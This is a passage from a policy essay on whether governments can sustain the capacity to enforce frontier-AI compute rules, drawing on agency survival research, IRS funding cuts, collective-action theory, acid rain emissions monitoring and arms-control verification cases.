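| Leadership must include both parties | 1.16 (0.55) | 3.2 |
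| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 (0.22) | 0.5 |
| Regulates private activity | 0.94 (0.31) | 2.6 |

The largest multiple is the least reliable, because only one agency excluded from reorganisation ever closed. The estimate for fixed terms is also weak. A commission lasts longer than other agencies only if its members have fixed terms and come from both parties.

Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and for divided government when it was created, but popular agencies may still have received better protection from the start. He thought protected agencies last partly because laws are hard to pass and partly because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less desire to close them. He assumed the link to Congress's preferences and did not measure it.

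Lewis measured whether agencies survived as organisations, not whether their work continued. When an agency closes, its functions usually move to another one, and an agency can keep its name and statute while a hostile government leaves it idle. Lewis cites research finding that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through new appointments, even though its members had fixed terms.

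On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court removed one of the main forms of protection when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The 6–3 decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate decision the same day. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, *Slaughter* covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. An AI commission with powers to investigate and penalise companies would very probably fall under it.

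Congress could still give an AI regulator a basis in statute and a multi-year budget, and keep its staff under civil service rules. None of these would fully protect the regulator from a change of government, and putting them all in place can take a long time. *Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies* notes that the federal government adopted merit-based hiring in 1883 but did not protect the people it hired from dismissal until 1912.

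### The tax inspectors

The Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax agency, lost about 20% of its budget after inflation and about 22% of its staff between 2010 and 2018, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of individual tax returns audited fell from 0.9% for tax year 2010 to 0.25% for 2019. This happened even though the agency should be difficult to weaken, because it rests on statute, its staff are mostly career officials, and its audits bring in more money than they cost.

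Frequent change of government does not explain this decline very well. The cuts began after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010, while a Democrat was president. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2017 and 2018 and did not restore the money. They had long opposed a larger IRS, and in 2013 the agency admitted that it had singled out conservative groups for extra scrutiny when they applied for tax-exempt status. That gave them a concrete reason to fear misuse. This fear fits the first prediction, but it did not depend on which party expected to lose the next election.

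The Democrats' response fits the second prediction better. In August 2022, a few months before midterm elections in which they were widely expected to lose the House, they voted to give the IRS roughly $80 billion over ten years, including about $46 billion for enforcement. No Republican voted for it. The money did not depend on annual budget votes, which gave it some protection from the next Congress.

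The protection lasted less than a year. After winning the House, Republicans demanded cuts during negotiations over the debt limit and the budget. Congress took back about $1.4 billion in 2023, about $20 billion in 2024 and another $20 billion in 2025, mostly from enforcement, which together came to more than half of the original sum. President Biden, who had signed the 2022 law, also signed the first two cuts. Republicans secured those two without holding the presidency by attaching their demands to bills that the government had to pass.

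Two estimates suggest that the cut to the IRS's funding increased the deficit. Boning, Hendren and colleagues estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023) that an extra dollar spent on auditing taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, and a dollar spent on the poorer half about $5. Much of this comes in later years, because people report more income after being audited. The CBO estimated in 2024 that taking $20 billion from the IRS would reduce revenue by $44 billion over a decade, or $2.20 per dollar cut. Its figure is lower partly because it covers a whole programme of hiring and training, while the other study measures the return on additional audits.

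The staff were even less secure than the money. In early 2025, under President Trump, the IRS sent dismissal notices to about 7,000 probationary employees, who had weaker job protection. Many had been hired with the 2022 money. Thousands of others accepted offers to resign, and by mid-year the agency had lost more than a quarter of its revenue agents, who carry out complex audits. It began 2026 with about a quarter fewer employees than a year earlier. A new government could restore the money in a single budget, but replacement staff would need years of training.

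The case partly supports both predictions. In line with the second, a party that expected to lose still built capacity and tried to protect it. But its opponents could reverse the investment within a few years through the budget, much as Kansas had disabled its civil service law, which supports the first prediction's account of the risk. Enforcement is particularly exposed because it needs money every year.

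### The compute reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute

US policy on frontier AI had even less protection. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government any models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with safety test results and the measures protecting the model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at the speed used earlier. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

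In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when the government changed. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, but the Act produces no reports unless officials use it to require them.

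The US AI Safety Institute fared better. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency of the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and develop methods for evaluating them. It had no power to compel companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to their models before and after release. Senators introduced a bill to establish the institute in law, and a committee approved it, but Congress did not pass it.

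In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate emphasised national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the assessment of foreign AI systems, and American competitiveness. CAISI continued to work with the two companies, and in the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testing survived the change of government without a statute, apparently because the new administration had its own uses for it. A change of name alone would not count as the end of an agency in Lewis's data, although a change of mandate can alter an agency's work considerably.

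This history does not clearly favour either prediction. The Biden administration knew that it might lose and created new capacity anyway, which counts against the simplest version of the first prediction. But it built little, since the institute was small and the reporting duty left most of the cost to companies. The second prediction implies that the administration would have secured a statute, and it did not get one. De Figueiredo assumes that weak groups have the opportunity to insulate their policies, but governments that expect to lose often have narrow majorities or none, so they may be least able to legislate insulation when they most want it.

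The two AI cases also differ in what reversal meant for the next government. Revoking the executive order took one signature and saved companies some trouble. Closing the institute would have meant losing evaluators whom the new administration wanted. Two cases and one change of government are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

### When the officials leave

Parties and officials can change independently, and losing officials may harm an inspectorate more than a change of party. In Michigan, under patronage, both changed after Republicans lost the election of 1932, having controlled the legislature for four decades. Figures collected by Ting and colleagues show that 11.3% of employees in the state departments left in the year to March 1932, and 22.9% in the year to March 1934, after the Democrats took over. Reformers complained about the cost of training replacements, and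 in 1937 the state adopted a civil service.

Civil service rules are meant to keep experienced staff in place when the government changes, but they protect an agency's leaders less. In 2025 the IRS had at least six commissioners or acting commissioners, most of them under the same president. An agency can therefore lose its direction and its specialists without any change of party. Losing specialists is a particular danger for an AI regulator, whose engineers could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

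Job security also affects how much officials learn. Ting and colleagues cite a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which officials who care about policy acquire expertise only if they expect to stay long enough to use it. An engineer who expects to be dismissed after the next election has little reason to spend two years learning how to use a data center's power readings to tell whether it is training an AI model, especially if no other employer needs that skill.

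## Do widely shared benefits help or hinder?

A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe would protect nearly everyone, including people who voted against it. Besley and Persson argue that such benefits make enforcement capacity a safe investment, because whoever governs next will value them too. The economist Mancur Olson and the political scientist James Q. Wilson concluded nearly the opposite. They thought that people who each gain a little seldom organise to defend a policy, while the few companies that pay for it have good reason to fight it.

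The two literatures differ over how a benefit comes to matter to a politician. In Besley and Persson's model, the government pursues its own group's interests without being asked. In Olson's and Wilson's accounts, somebody has to spend time and money pressing for the policy.

### Why large groups seldom organise

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interest usually keeps people from acting on a common interest, contrary to what social scientists had often assumed. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing, so each member would rather let others contribute. Unless the group is small, or someone can force or reward contributions, the campaign never starts, even if all the members agree on the goal.

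Suppose an AI inspectorate would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million households, or $1 billion in all, and would cost five developers $60 million each, or $300 million. Either side can run a $2 million campaign that shifts the chance of the inspectorate getting its budget by five percentage points. The households' campaign would gain them an expected $50 million, 25 times what it costs. But each household's share of that gain is 50 cents, and a household that donated $10 could expect to get back only a few millionths of a dollar, because its donation would barely change the odds. A developer that spent $2 million to fund the whole opposing campaign could expect to save $3 million.

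Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the common goal alone, as each developer does here. If there were 50 developers losing $6 million each, none would spend $2 million alone to save an expected $300,000, but a trade association could collect $40,000 from each. This would be an intermediate group in Olson's terms, small enough for members to notice who has not paid. The households are a latent group, in which nobody notices one missing contribution.

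Trade associations fit this account. Of the 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson also expected single industries to lobby more successfully than business as a whole, because business as a whole is a latent group. Industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation. A compute rule that burdens a handful of chip makers and AI developers therefore faces stronger opposition than one that costs every company a little. Nvidia is large enough to lobby without an association, and it has lobbied against chip export controls.

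Public ignorance adds to the imbalance. Coglianese, a legal scholar, points out that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, so they rarely punish politicians who support harmful ones.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell dispute Olson's claim about size, arguing that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical studies support this. A campaign costs about the same however many people it benefits, so a few rich or unusually committed members can pay for everyone. AI safety advocacy seems to fit this pattern, since a few wealthy donors have funded much of it. These donors can pay for research and lobbying, but they cannot supply the votes that make politicians fear losing office.

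### Four kinds of politics

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought the economists' theory that industries capture their regulators was misguided, and he sent students into government agencies to test it. In the concluding chapter of the resulting book, published in 1980, he classified policies by who gains and who pays. The examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching handout.

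| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases |

In client politics, a small group benefits at the expense of a public that barely notices. Interest-group politics sets two organised sides against each other. Majoritarian politics has no strong lobby on either side, so the outcome depends on broad public opinion. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest case for reformers, because the opponents are organised but the beneficiaries are not. Wilson thought such policies could still pass if someone took up the public's cause, such as an ambitious senator or a campaigner like Ralph Nader, who drew attention to unsafe cars in the 1960s.

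Compute rules seem at first to belong with entrepreneurial politics, but each type could also go elsewhere.

Export controls reduce chip makers' sales, while everyone in the country shares the main benefit, national security. But security officials are paid to argue for that benefit, so it has organised defenders from the start. American AI developers may also gain when Chinese competitors cannot buy the best chips. If these developers lobby for the controls, the issue becomes interest-group politics, in which one part of the industry opposes another.

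Training thresholds burden the few developers whose models exceed them. A large developer may still welcome the duties if it can afford the paperwork more easily than a smaller competitor can. The policy would then resemble client politics, with the leading companies as clients. This is less plausible at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which small companies do not reach, than at 10^24.

Data-center inspection is the most uncertain of the three. Owners bear the disruption and the risk to trade secrets, so the burden is concentrated. But if taxpayers fund the inspectors and the visits are brief, most of the burden is spread across the public, and the politics become majoritarian. Companies that sell monitoring devices or audits would have a concentrated interest in strict inspection, although that industry hardly exists yet.

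The placement can also change between passing the law and funding it. Voters may hear about a new statute on AI catastrophes, and an unenforced statute costs companies little. When the legislature later decides how many engineers to hire, companies are still following the issue but most voters aren't.

### Strict rules with weak enforcement

A politician can exploit this difference by giving the public a strict law and the companies a weak inspectorate. Murray Edelman made a similar argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wrote that unorganised publics often settle for the reassurance of a statute, while organised groups get the tangible results they want from the way officials administer it. Enforcement may also be weak because a legislator who sincerely wants the rule has more urgent uses for the money.

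Enforcement suits such a compromise because it is hard to observe. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, note that it attracts much less attention than lawmaking. They reject the common view that unenforced law must indicate a weak or corrupt state. They describe a range from full enforcement to none. In between, officials may spare certain groups (selective enforcement) or suspend action for a time while keeping the option of resuming it (forbearance).

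Governments have several motives for enforcing rules weakly. Dewey and colleagues cite research on Bavaria, where local politicians competing with other German states cut tax inspections of small and medium-sized companies. They also cite Latin American agencies that stopped enforcing labour law when freer trade increased competition. A government that fears losing the AI race could enforce rules less strictly against its own developers for the same reason. It could also tolerate minor violations in exchange for information about larger ones.

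Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a government is choosing not to enforce a law or lacks the capacity to. Capacity changes slowly, so if compliance rises and falls with elections, Dewey and colleagues infer that the state could have enforced the law all along. This test is of little use for a new AI regulator, which has no record to compare. Forbearance also requires that officials be able to resume enforcement whenever they like, and a government that never hires the engineers gives up that option.

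The legislature could try to catch such failures itself. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described two ways it can supervise an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of the agency's decisions on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and respond when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on decisions that are in order, while a complaint comes from someone who cares, and a legislator who resolves it can take the credit.

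An agency that supervises companies can also use both methods. A tax office, for example, audits some returns at random and follows up tips about others. Waiting for complaints works well if somebody notices the violation and suffers from it, as an unpaid worker does. Hardly anyone outside the company would notice an undeclared training run, and it may harm nobody until long afterwards. Complaints would probably come from employees, cloud companies, competitors and journalists. Press reports, for instance, drew attention to Megaspeed, a chip buyer based in Singapore. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes them a more reliable source. An agency would still need to search regularly to find hidden sites.

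A legislature that relies on complaints will also hear far more about excessive enforcement than about neglect. Hall and Miler (2008), who examined why legislators intervene in agency decisions, describe the people who raise the alarm as "disaffected interests", which for a compute rule are mostly the regulated companies. These companies know immediately when an inspector demands their code, whereas citizens do not know when an inspector has missed a hidden cluster.

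### Disasters, fees and rivals

A disaster can temporarily draw attention to a problem. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon called crises and disasters that do this "focusing events". He thought they led to new policy only when a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood were also present. For example, Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

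In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more work on prevention than hurricanes did. He attributed this partly to an organised community of scientists and engineers who had proposals ready. Organisation therefore still matters after a disaster. A serious AI incident would probably help those who had already drafted an inspection law and worked out the staffing costs. Public attention also fades, often before an agency has finished recruiting, so advocates have to secure funding while attention lasts.

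In July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Only three members voted against it. The board gets most of its money from an annual fee on listed companies, so it does not need Congress to vote on its funding each year. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board, but the Senate's budget rules kept the measure out of the final bill.

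Fees shift a cost spread across taxpayers onto a few companies, which, by Olson's argument, are likely to resist. Companies nevertheless accept fees that pay for something they want. Drug makers agreed to fund reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration in 1992 because slow approvals were costing them sales. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market, so the fees strengthened the reviews that companies wanted before the monitoring that might harm them.

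An AI regulator has less to offer companies in return for a fee. Chip makers might pay for faster decisions on export licences, but the Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, forbids charging for licence applications. Rules based on a training threshold don't require developers to wait for approval, so the regulator would have to impose the fee as a levy, as the EU does on very large online platforms under its Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged that levy, and in 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt the calculation method.

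A fee also does not guarantee a regulator's independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, yet Congress still sets its budget every year.

Some companies gain when a government polices their competitors. When powerful groups oppose a regulation that would benefit the public, Wansley (2015) recommends setting another private interest against them. In 2008, for example, American timber companies joined environmental groups in supporting a ban on imports of illegally logged wood, which undercut their prices. Anthropic, an AI developer, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, partly on the ground that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety work. Such allies want the law enforced against others, and they may stop supporting a rule once it restricts them more than their rivals.

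Governments can also organise the people who benefit from a policy. The American Farm Bureau grew out of county associations that many states required before they would pay for an agricultural adviser. Members got the adviser's help first, which gave each farmer a private reason to join, and by 1921 the bureau had 466,000 members and a powerful lobby. After an agreement limited how much the advisers could do for the bureau, membership fell to 163,000 by 1933. Olson thought membership almost certainly fell because farmers lost this private benefit, since the bureau was winning more for farmers in general than before.

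Reformers in the Brazilian state of Ceará relied more on publicity. *What Is State Capacity?* (Khemani 2019) describes how, from 1987, they filled the radio with public health information while recruiting a new corps of health workers. The workers told mothers not to vote for local politicians who obstructed vaccination. Within a few years, vaccination coverage rose from 25% to 90% and infant mortality fell by 36%. Unlike these mothers, who could see whether a health worker had visited, citizens have no similar way of judging an AI inspectorate.

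### The acid rain monitors

Acid rain control in the United States began as entrepreneurial politics. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, many of them in the Midwest, damaged lakes and people's health far downwind. Bills to limit these emissions failed throughout the 1980s. The deadlock ended after George H. W. Bush became president and proposed a programme, and George Mitchell, from the downwind state of Maine, became Senate majority leader.

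The 1990 law capped total emissions and divided the cap into allowances of one ton each. Congress gave most of the allowances to existing plants for free, and plants could buy and sell them. Coal-fired units had to measure sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide continuously. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) explains that plant owners installed, ran and tested the equipment, and sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. EPA checked the data with software and audited some plants in person. Units burning oil or gas could estimate their emissions from fuel use.

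Taxpayers paid for an office to do the checking, and the industry paid for the measurements. Most utilities were regulated monopolies at the time and could usually pass such costs on to their customers, so their owners bore less of the cost than it seemed.

The rules also penalised poor measurement. If a monitor failed, the owner had to fill the gap with substitute figures, which became less favourable to the plant the more often the monitor was out of service. If an instrument read too low in tests, its readings were corrected upward. Owners whose monitors tested well needed only one accuracy test a year instead of two.

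A plant without enough allowances automatically owed a fixed sum per ton, normally without a court case, and had to make up the excess emissions the following year. Congress fixed the penalty in the statute, which left officials little room for leniency. In 2004 the owners of four units out of 3,391 paid about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons, when allowances for those tons would have cost at most $139,500. Overall compliance was about 99%, and EPA brought only nine enforcement cases over monitoring in ten years.

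Schakenbach and colleagues worked for EPA, so they were assessing their own programme. The compliance rate they report also reflects how easy it was to comply. Allowances cost about $300 and the penalty was $2,963, so a plant that ran short had an obvious reason to buy more. The monitors also contributed by revealing shortfalls, since nobody could have charged the penalty without a reliable figure for tons emitted.

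Allowance trading gave emissions monitoring organised defenders among the utilities. A utility that had bought allowances, or hoped to sell some, lost money if competitors could under-report their emissions and flood the market with spare allowances. EPA's *Critical Principles* credits public data on emissions and trading with giving businesses confidence in the market and adding another layer of scrutiny. Competitors and local residents could use the data to report suspected problems, which made their complaints more useful.

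Timing also helped. The monitoring rule dates from January 1993 (EPA 1999) and required most coal-fired units to comply by 1 January 1995 (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). For most of those units, the cap took effect only in 2000, after five years of measurement. IISD's *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (2026) recommends a similar sequence because early monitoring trains the regulator and the companies and provides evidence for setting caps and thresholds.

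Parts of this design would carry over to compute. A law could treat missing usage logs as evidence that a customer trained at full speed. Without logs, the earlier hypothetical customer, with 10,000 H100s for 60 days, would count as having used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the reporting threshold. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep its logs. A fixed penalty could also replace some litigation.

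The measurement is harder to copy. Smokestacks stay in place and their sulphur dioxide can be measured without knowing the plant's purpose, whereas chips can be moved and their power draw may not reveal whether they are training a model or serving customers. Utilities also cared about each other's figures because misreporting by one directly cost the others money. Honest developers would not face that direct loss unless governments issued tradable compute permits.

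### When each prediction should hold

Besley and Persson's prediction should hold when politicians take the full benefit of protection into account. That is likely if the danger threatens them personally, as an invasion does, or if voters would quickly notice a failure and know whom to blame. The parties also have to agree that the danger is real.

Olson's and Wilson's prediction should hold when a few companies bear the costs, the harm has not yet happened, and citizens cannot tell good enforcement from bad. It is even more likely to hold if the inspectorate depends on annual budgets. Compute rules meet most of these conditions until a serious incident occurs.

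To combine the two predictions, suppose that lobbying reduces the weight politicians give to a common need. In the earlier example, an inspectorate useful only in a crisis had a value of 1.25, which was enough to justify investment. If politicians respond to only 70% of that value because the beneficiaries do not lobby, it falls to about 0.88 and they do not invest, even if they have no fear of what their successors would do.

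## When do rival states build inspection systems together?

Lobbying and elections can stop a government from paying for inspectors at home. When two rival states agree on a limit, each must also let the other's inspectors, or a third party both trust, into places it would rather keep private. This remains an obstacle even if both governments sincerely want restraint and have the money.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and that rivals who agreed to limit their weapons could settle their disputes on similar terms for much less. They think fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why rivals rarely agree to such limits, because a state that is not cheating can prove it by admitting inspectors. But inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack. Someone who checks a base for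 banned missiles also sees how the base is guarded and what else it holds.

### Too little access and too much

In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches it. Without a deal, the first state arms and the second may respond with an arms race or a war. Both are expensive, so a deal would leave the two sides with more to share. The first state keeps to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

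The left side is the reward the state risks by cheating, where S is the value the deal saves. The state loses this reward if its arming succeeds, which everyone then notices, or if its rival catches it first. In each period, arming succeeds with probability λ, and the rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where W is what the state could obtain once armed, V is what it would get as punishment, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ discounts the next period.

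Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for τ. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because the more the watching state's inspectors see, the better that state would do in a conflict. Past some point, it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The table's example assumes a disputed prize worth 10 in total. A conflict would leave the watching state with 5.2 and the other state with 3, but successful arming would raise the other state's payoff to 7. The example sets δ to 0.9, λ to 0.3 and k to 0.1. Spies and satellites alone detect 20% of attempts to arm. The other state loses whatever the watching state gains from inspections.

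| Gain to the watching state from ten more points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the other state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 51% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 65% | 56% | No |

In the last row, no level of inspection satisfies both states, although both would be better off with a deal. The minimum level rises down the table because a watching state that has become stronger offers less in return for compliance. Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of inspectors out of the model because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

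If intelligence services can already detect violations well enough, rivals can agree on a limit without any inspections. The great powers did this for large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, since a battleship took years to build in an open yard. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

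How closely states need to inspect each other also depends on how strict the limit is. A few secret nuclear weapons would give a cheating state a much larger advantage if other states had none than if each had a hundred, so a complete ban needs closer inspection than a cap.

### Technologies that inspectors cannot tell apart

Some technologies make this conflict much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 of them by two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors need to look more closely when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors come across more unrelated secrets.

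Vaynman and Volpe expect hardly any agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, which they consider flawed because of verification problems.

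A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the US Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites. Two further rounds of talks also failed.

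Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections.

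The two papers disagree about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing in the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that Soviet missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles had moved into underground silos while the rockets grew larger and flew from well-known sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors may help less with AI than making what is inspected easier to recognise, for instance by keeping large training clusters apart from data centers that serve customers.

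Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They recommend rules on how states use AI rather than limits on what they possess, and accept that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their pessimism fits military AI better than it fits compute. A cap on the size of training runs applies whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. Banning all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check than banning tanks, but the civilian economy would have lost its trucks. A strict compute cap would likewise restrict civilian AI, and it would not solve the problem of integration, because the inspected data centers would still hold other people's secrets.

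### Missile inspections after 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not keep count of the missiles because their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors.

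The second round succeeded with narrower access. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, day and night. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, in The Moscow Times, explains that American inspectors at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk had to make sure no banned SS-20 missile left inside a slightly larger SS-25, which the INF Treaty permitted. A sensor could identify the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one.

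Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case in which better procedures made inspection safe enough. But Soviet leaders had also come to believe that the military's objections protected bureaucratic incompetence more than they protected Soviet power. The effect of the sensor therefore can't be separated from that of new leadership in this case. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

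When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, the United States had no agency to carry out the inspections. Reagan ordered one on 15 January 1988, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, and the U.S. Government Manual's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996) dates its establishment to 26 January. Its initial staff, about 40 people according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, was too small. *Setting Up An Agency* describes working weeks of 60 to 70 hours that spring, while a naval officer pressed the armed services to release Russian linguists and missile specialists.

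Inspections under the INF Treaty began on 1 July 1988, less than seven months after the signing, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The DoD Inspector General reported that the agency had about 200 staff and an operation and maintenance budget of $40 million in the 1989 fiscal year. Its teams had 130 Soviet missile sites to cover, and they monitored the elimination of 1,846 Soviet missiles. They did not find the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to East Germany before the treaty and had not mentioned in the negotiations. East Germany disclosed that it had them in 1990.

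### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting Iraq when it missed the country's nuclear weapons programme. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that states declared. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared projects in other buildings there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to accept much wider inspections, which uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium.

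The agency's governing board responded in 1992 by confirming that inspectors could request access to undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request the following year. In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states could choose to accept. A state that accepts it must report on nuclear research, uranium mines and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and must usually admit inspectors within 24 hours. Inspectors can take samples from surfaces, since tiny particles can reveal what a plant has processed. The state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

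The agency gained these powers while its member states were holding its regular budget to roughly zero real growth, a limit that lasted from the mid-1980s until 2003. The protocol still produced results. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a very small quantity of uranium four years earlier. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it.

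Iraq was a special case because the inspections followed a military defeat. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. The office responsible for hiding weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal banned work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

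Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspections weak. The infiltration is still a serious warning for anyone proposing a neutral inspectorate, since states will admit it only if they believe their enemies cannot use it.

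### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after joining. From January 1995, member states negotiated a protocol under which a new organisation would collect declarations, visit laboratories and investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would endanger secrets without making it much easier to catch a cheat. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn their production methods, and American officials wanted to protect research on defences against biological attack. Cheating was hard to detect because a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine uses much the same equipment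 as one that grows it for a weapon, and staff can quickly remove the evidence. More intrusive visits might have made cheating easier to detect, but they would have put secrets at greater risk.

The Bush administration, which had taken office in January, was sceptical of several international agreements. Its scepticism does not fully explain the failure, because the Clinton administration had also resisted routine visits. American secrecy also caused suspicion. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret US biodefence projects, including one that had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement. In 2006 member states created a support unit with three staff and no power to inspect.

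| | INF Treaty | IAEA after 1991 | Biological weapons protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of too little inspection | Hidden mobile missiles | Another programme like Iraq's | Weapons work in ordinary laboratories |
| Fear of too much | Exposure of other weapons | Industrial espionage | Exposure of drug-making and biodefence |
| Result | New agencies on both sides | Wider powers for existing inspectors | No inspectorate |
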